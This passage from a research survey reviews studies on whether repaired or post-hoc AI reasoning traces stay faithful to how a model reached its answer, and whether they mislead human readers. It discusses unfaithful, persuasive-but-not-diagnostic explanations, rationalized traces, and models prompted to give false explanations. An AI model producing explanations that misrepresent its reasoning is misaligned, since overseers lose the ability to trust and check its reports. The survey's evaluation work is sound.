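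Like the external models, a model that repairs another model's trace has access to the question and the answer but not the computation, so it may well replace the original reasons with ones it would have used itself. Judging by the table, this would usually reduce the gain by only a few points. But the employee example shows that even when the average loss is small, the substitution can make every prediction wrong in some cases. Having a model repair its own traces might preserve more of the advantage.

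This is only indirect evidence about repair because the external models wrote their explanations from scratch. A repairer starts with the original trace and may keep most of it, including any information it contains about how the first model reaches its answers. If GPT-5.2's explanation had misstated the employee's salary but correctly emphasized the short time at the company, an editor could fix the salary without making the explanation any less predictive. The external models also explained their own answers, whereas a repairer has to defend the first model's answer. Their explanations were short and covered judgments about a list of features rather than calculations in which one wrong step leads to the next.

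Length can also affect how well observers predict a model's other answers. For the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for users led to better predictions than the full reasoning traces, which averaged 722 words compared with 135 for the explanations. The researchers suggest that observers may have trouble finding the important factors in a long trace, and that only the explanation prompt explicitly asked for those factors. A repaired trace that also leaves out false starts could therefore score higher just because it is easier to use. A fair test would compare the repaired trace with a version of the original that was shortened but not corrected.

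### Finding out what to write

*Would this change your answer?* suggests that current tools for reading a model's activations would do little to help a repairer make up for being an outsider. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with another model and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that model's behaviour. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that read the other model's activations. None of the tools led to better predictions than the conversation alone.

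The tools sometimes found useful information. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error, and one of the tools correctly revealed how the model had interpreted them. But the tools' output almost never described a feature of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour, and other readings missed the relevant information or misled Claude.

Changing the prompt and running the model again is more direct. In the same study, an automated investigator ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, sampling the model's response 30 times per prompt, and then wrote an explanation based on the results. The researchers found many of these explanations compelling but didn't treat them as the truth, because many probably left out important details or were partly wrong. They evaluated predictions using only the measured effects of the changes. A repairer should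 likewise not assume that a compelling explanation is true.

### When people make the predictions

Most of the observers so far were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared them with people. They changed StrategyQA questions in seven ways, for example by adding background facts, replacing a key term or changing "all" to "some". The people and two model judges predicted answers with and without explanations.

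The explanations raised the model judges' accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. The 28 people improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could well be due to chance. The gain was about 5% by the formula above. The people's average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Some of the model judges' improvement may have come from making more predictions, since a judge could decline to predict an answer if it decided it had too little information. On questions with added background facts, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declined.

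On the questions that people also answered, the model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the people in that study had passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth let people predict the answers however they liked. Results from model judges, including the comparison of borrowed explanations, may therefore overstate how much an ordinary reader learns.

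Participants' written reasons help explain why they improved so little. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. But some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as "persuasive but not diagnostic". A repair that adds a convincing reason could have the same effect.

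The benefit also depended on the changed questions. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% on questions with added background facts, but fell from 56% to 54% on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. In the pencil problem, asking about 13 boxes would be a poor test for most observers. Anyone who can multiply would already expect a competent model to answer 89, so neither trace could add much. The changed questions need to include some that the model gets wrong, or some where the possible histories lead to different answers, such as the original question without the colleague's remark.

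### Testing the tests

These tests would be easier to trust if researchers could try them on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, using a method they call Causal Diagnosticity.

The researchers taught two copies of a model different false facts. One copy learned that Rihanna is a lawyer and the other that she is a researcher. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second, although the answer is the same. The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves so that each one would mention the relevant fact.

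A test's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives some of the results for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. It leaves out a fourth task, on analogies, because the models often did not adopt the false facts there.

| Test | Checking facts | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
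|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the trace with dots | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
| Mistake insertion | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| Simulatability (same question) | 0.501, 0.507 | 0.499, 0.500 | 0.502, 0.512 |

Replacing the whole trace with dots was the most reliable test. It was the only test that did significantly better than chance on multi-step questions, which are the closest to ordinary reasoning traces. This is a reason to be careful with early answering and mistake insertion, especially when someone else wrote the trace, as in a repair.

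For the tests that alter the trace, the table's scores are based on how much the answer's probability changes. Many studies record only whether the answer changes, which was less sensitive here. On fact-checking with Qwen2.5-7B, early answering scored 0.756 using probabilities but 0.496 using only whether the answer changed.

Simulatability scored almost exactly at chance when an observer predicted the model's answer to the same question, not a changed one. Both explanations about Rihanna support the answer no, so an observer would predict no after reading either. If the question were changed to "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", the two copies should give different answers, and only the faithful explanation would lead to the right prediction. The result is a good reason to change the question, as Chen and colleagues and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* do, and is not evidence against their tests.

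One object-counting example is almost exactly a repair. The question is how many items in the list "apple, dog, grape" are fruit. One copy of the model has learned that apples are animals and dogs are fruit, so it should count the dog and the grape and answer two. An editor would correct the explanation to "apple and grape are fruits", which is true and supports the same correct answer but is unfaithful to this copy.

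Removing the dog from the list would distinguish the two explanations. The copy should then answer "one", as its original explanation predicts, whereas the repaired explanation predicts "two". Zaman and Srivastava did not run this test, but their method could supply many such pairs. The errors would be artificial, and researchers would have to check that the model had learned each false fact, but they would then know what the answer depended on before repairing the explanation.

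## Whether readers are more convinced and whether they can tell

An experiment on a model can show that an edited explanation is unfaithful, but testing whether the edit also makes it more convincing requires human readers. A convinced reader might accept the answer, report more trust in the model, overlook an error, or feel that they understand how the model reached its answer. Researchers measure these reactions separately because an edit can affect one without affecting the others.

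### Planting errors in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgment about an image and a short description, together with its reasoning. The 400 scenarios came from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. For every scenario, the researchers prepared one judgment that matched the label and one that did not. They had GPT-4V write reasoning without errors, checked it, and then either left it unchanged or inserted one error.

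To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict relied on and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to deny its original claim. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

Each participant saw one scenario and said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. They rated agreement and trust from 1 to 7. The last two columns of the table split the trust ratings by whether the verdict matched the benchmark's label.

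| Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Agreement | Trust | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

This study did not test repairs, but treating each loss of trust in the table as a gain gives a rough estimate of what a repair would achieve. By that estimate, removing a contradiction would raise average trust by 0.90 points, removing a hallucination by 1.01, and filling an omission by only 0.37. A repair usually starts from a right answer, so the column for right verdicts is a better guide. The gains in that column are 1.35, 1.43 and 0.73 points, respectively, so filling an omission still gains the least, but the gain is no longer small.

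Filling an omission would not increase trust in wrong verdicts, and removing a contradiction would increase it by only 0.42 points. Removing contradictions everywhere would therefore widen the difference in trust between right and wrong verdicts from 1.55 points to 2.48. This supports the case for repair, but it probably depends on the subject. Most people can reject a verdict on a moral question, however persuasive the model's argument is, because they have their own opinion about it, but they can't do this with an unfamiliar point of physics.

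Reading the results backwards also means assuming that removing an error has the opposite effect to planting one. The errors in a model's own traces are often subtler than the planted ones and may occur together, and an editor's correction may fit the surrounding text less well than the original sentence did. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody compared a trace before and after a change. Park and colleagues also didn't test what any verdict depended on, so their results only concern plausibility.

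### Who would be more convinced

Readers of flawed reasoning who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for clean reasoning. A repair would therefore increase trust almost entirely among readers attentive enough to notice the error.

This comparison is less reliable than the table because the researchers couldn't assign people to notice an error. Some participants may have reported an error because they disliked the verdict. When the reasoning was clean, 27% still reported an error if the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% if it was right.

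The flaw in the pencil trace is most like a contradiction, since most adults can see that 12 × 8 is not 86. Correcting it would probably convince many readers. The flaw in the Putnam solution is an omission, because Claude skipped the proof. If readers respond to it as they do to moral reasoning, many would have accepted the solution as it was, and adding the proof would raise their trust less. Yet the added proof has less support in Claude's own text than the corrected arithmetic does, so the most convincing edits are not always the least faithful.

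Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined six models' reasoning with no planted errors. Models have trouble finding omissions too. When the researchers asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it detected 31% of the omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it detected 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of the clean reasoning in both cases. When they told it to look for missing premises, it detected 90% of the omissions but flagged half of the clean reasoning. An automatic repairer with that instruction would add steps to many traces that had no gap.

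### A more confident tone

Turning a hesitant trace into an orderly argument, as *MiraMind* does for training data, may also make it sound more certain. Park and colleagues tested tone separately by changing a few words, using "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "clearly" in another. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Trust barely changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively.

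These percentages seem to include the clean reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, where it would do the most harm. A confident rewrite could make readers less likely to find an error the editor missed, even if it doesn't make them say they trust the model more.

### When readers cannot judge the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose readers who had studied the subject but would usually be unable to check the answer. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

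There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, one also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The last two read explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One of these groups read an argument for the answer, and the other read arguments for and against it. False trust in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so someone accepting answers at random would score about 50%.

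| What participants saw | Accepted (%) | Accepted when right (%) | Accepted when wrong (%) | False trust (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| Full trace | 64.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

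In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same number of wrong ones. Their accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group. These figures don't fit well with the paper's abstract, which concludes that traces and arguments for the answer are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

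False trust was also highest when there was no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to judge whether it was right. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information. The description "persuasive but not informative" best fits the argument for the answer, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. However, it also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points.

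Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each group made only 200 judgments, so the rise in accuracy with the full trace amounts to about 13 more correct judgments.

The study's most relevant result for repair comes from asking participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Palod and colleagues found that participants said yes 83.0% of the time for V3's arguments for the answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace. Readers therefore felt that they learned more about R1's reasoning from the arguments of V3, which had not produced the answers, than from the text R1 wrote before answering.

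V3 wrote its arguments from scratch, whereas a repair would keep much of the original trace. R1's traces are also long and hard to follow, so the ratings may partly reflect ease of reading. Still, critics of repair would predict this result if repair is meant to produce a clean argument for a fixed answer.

It also bears on the worry that polishing traces removes a clue to wrong answers. The percentages Palod and colleagues give for each group imply that 56% of R1's answers were wrong when participants found the trace unhelpful, and 45% when they found it helpful. The corresponding figures for V3's arguments are about 53% and 49%. Unhelpfulness was thus a modest warning sign in R1's traces and barely one in V3's arguments. The groups are too small to settle the matter, and some participants may have called an explanation unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

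In V3, the arguments for and against an answer were also written after the fact, but people who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. So writing an explanation afterwards does not by itself mislead readers. It may matter more that an ordinary repair includes only arguments for the answer.

### The summaries that providers show

Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the trace. A summary is like a repair in that another program may write it after the model has finished, with the answer in view. It can also hide an error without correcting it. "The model multiplied the boxes by the pencils in each and subtracted the broken ones" would be a fair summary of the pencil trace, but a reader would not learn about the 86.

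In their study, the summary kept only part of the trace's apparent benefit. Accuracy was 53.8% with the answer alone, 56.2% with the summary and 60.4% with the full trace. The summary hardly made people more willing to accept answers, so the study offers little evidence that shortening a trace makes it more persuasive.

The effect may depend on what readers already know. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged 79.2% of R1's answers correctly with the summary and 63.6% with the full trace. When they thought they might solve the problem given more time, they did better with the trace (61.7%) than with the summary (51.8%). Readers who know the subject may need only a reminder of the main steps, while those who half know it may need the details to find a mistake. These subgroups are small, so this is only a possible explanation.

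*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a stronger effect of short explanations. In one phase, participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked, so they had good reason to overrule it at times. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of final decisions when shown no reasoning, 81.3% when shown brief reasoning and 81.7% when shown extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning therefore raised agreement almost as much as extensive reasoning did. It may have been more persuasive here because participants were making a decision with the AI's help, not checking whether its answer to an exam problem was right.

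Neither study compared summaries that reported the original errors with summaries that left them out. That comparison would show how much more convincing a summary is when it repairs the reasoning without saying so.

### Orderly formats

Some repairs change a trace's form as well as its content, for example by replacing unstructured reasoning with a plan and its execution. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve 140 problems in every format and kept the 27 for which all six answers were correct. They then inserted a single error into some of the traces and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find it.

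With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step in 95.5% of flawed traces and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of correct ones. With Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes a plan and then follows it, they found the faulty step in only 57.1% of flawed traces and raised a false alarm on 19.2% of correct ones. With Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller ones, they found 90.5% of the errors but raised the most false alarms, at 20.8%.

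Lim and colleagues have only weak evidence for a finding they emphasize, that people preferred formats that made checking harder. Of the 50 participants, 13 (26%) chose Plan-and-Solve as their overall favourite and 11 (22%) chose plain reasoning. Plain reasoning also received the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for how much people would rely on it.

The difference in how often they found errors is much larger, though each person judged only one trace per format in this part of the study. People located errors nearly as well with Least-to-Most as with plain reasoning, so the problem doesn't extend to all structured formats. Still, the result suggests that an editor who rewrites a trace as a neat plan could make any remaining error harder to find.

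### Which step led to which

Readers might still protect themselves if they could tell which steps had influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether they could, using simple school mathematics. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence without random variation. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, the original had depended on the deleted one.

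They then showed 80 people with university degrees the trace up to a particular sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences that sentence depended on. Participants also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote when the correct answer was missing from the trace. Over 50 questions, they were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better on it.

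Readers were often wrong even when they agreed with each other. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct on only 40% of those questions. Accuracy varied more with the model that produced the trace. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, which is below chance, on traces from Qwen3.

One example makes the result less surprising. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably look for an earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, and one of the four options did. But the number was also in the problem, so deleting that option changed nothing. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model went on to something else.

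The test therefore measures what led the model to write a particular sentence next, not what its answer depended on. A reader who wants to know where the 60 came from can reasonably look for the number. Levy and colleagues' results show that logical order is a poor guide to influence between sentences, at least in these traces, but they don't prove that people would fail to spot a hint that changed an answer.

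Editors read traces the same way. Someone who sees "12 × 8 = 86" followed by "86 − 15 = 81" will naturally assume that the product led to the subtraction and the subtraction to the answer, and will correct the numbers to fit. A reader of the repaired trace will then infer the same steps, but the agreement between editor and reader isn't evidence that the model followed them.

### False explanations, alone and side by side

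Researchers can also make a model give false explanations for its suggestions and test whether people trust it less. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. The assistant's suggestions came with different kinds of explanation, including some that the researchers had told the model to make false.

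When participants rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. Most agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant" whichever kind they had read. But they ranked responses with false explanations lower when they compared responses side by side.

Side-by-side comparison may thus help readers notice a misleading explanation, but users of an AI system normally see only one. This strengthens the case for keeping the original trace next to the repaired one. However, the comparison may not favour the more faithful version. The participants couldn't see how the model had chosen its headline, so they probably ranked the false explanations lower because they fitted the headline badly. A careful repair, by contrast, fits the answer better than the original trace did.

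Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the model's ordinary explanations were accurate, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If some of those were rationalizations too, the study compared obvious falsehoods with more plausible ones.

### Measuring both effects on the same explanations

No published study appears to have repaired flawed reasoning traces, kept the answers fixed, and measured both how convincing and how faithful the repaired traces were. Work on refining explanations with lists of influential words comes close. In that work, Wang and Atanasova kept the answer fixed and tested the rewritten explanations for faithfulness, but the explanations were short justifications, not reasoning traces. According to Sun, theirs is one of several papers in which people rated a small subset of the explanations as a quality check. Such a check can catch obvious damage but is not designed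 to measure how much more convinced readers become.

In *Cross-Refine* (2024), a second model suggests improvements to an explanation. People rated the results for coherence, insight and "perceived faithfulness". The last rating covers whether the text contains hallucinations or misinformation. That is closer to soundness than to faithfulness, because a rater could judge it without knowing what the model's answer depended on.

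Other studies have measured both how convincing and how faithful reasoning is, without repairing it. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) had people rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer on a sample of 100 questions, and compared these ratings with how much the answer's probability fell when the model unlearned what the step said. The correlation was only 0.15, rising to 0.27 when steps whose unlearning had made the answer more likely were left out. Chen and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision when they compared explanations of the same question.

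A weak correlation means that how convincing a step is poorly predicts how influential it is. It doesn't mean that making a step more convincing makes it less faithful. To test that, someone would have to edit the step and measure both properties again.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness, but GPT-4o supplied the plausibility scores and the sample was small. The correlation was also measured across models. Larger models tended to do better on both measures, which could happen even if each model's most plausible explanations were no more faithful than its others.

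*CAuSE* (2025) reports the opposite, a trade-off between the two. Its method trains a program to explain the decisions of a classifier that works with images and text, and measures plausibility by how closely the explanations resemble ones people wrote. The better the program matched the classifier, the less its explanations could resemble the human ones, because the classifier may not decide as people do. This gives good reason to expect a trade-off when a model's real grounds are strange to us, like the day of the week in the epilepsy example. But no readers took part in the measurement, so it doesn't show whether explanations that resemble human ones are more convincing.

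Faithfulness and plausibility can also improve together. Sun describes two methods that identify which parts of the input influenced a model and use them to guide a written explanation, one through training and the other by steering the model as it writes. Explanations from both methods scored better on tests of faithfulness, and people generally found them less repetitive, more helpful and better overall. Both methods guide new explanations rather than repair finished ones, and they use evidence about the model that an editor with only the trace lacks.

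An example from Sun and colleagues, who trained small models to do better on tests of faithfulness, suggests how a reasoning trace could become both more convincing and more faithful. The model had to choose which of four options would improve someone's health, given the fact that rest is good for health. Before the training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that this might not improve general health. Afterwards, it chose the spa trip again and gave rest as the reason. The later trace is surely more convincing, and the researchers cite it as a case of reasoning that agrees better with the answer. But if an editor had written the same sentence for the untrained model, it would have been just as convincing and no more faithful than the original.

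Sun and colleagues did not study readers because, like Jacovi and Goldberg, they doubt that people can judge faithfulness by reading. Researchers could still measure how much readers believe a repaired trace and test its faithfulness on the model.
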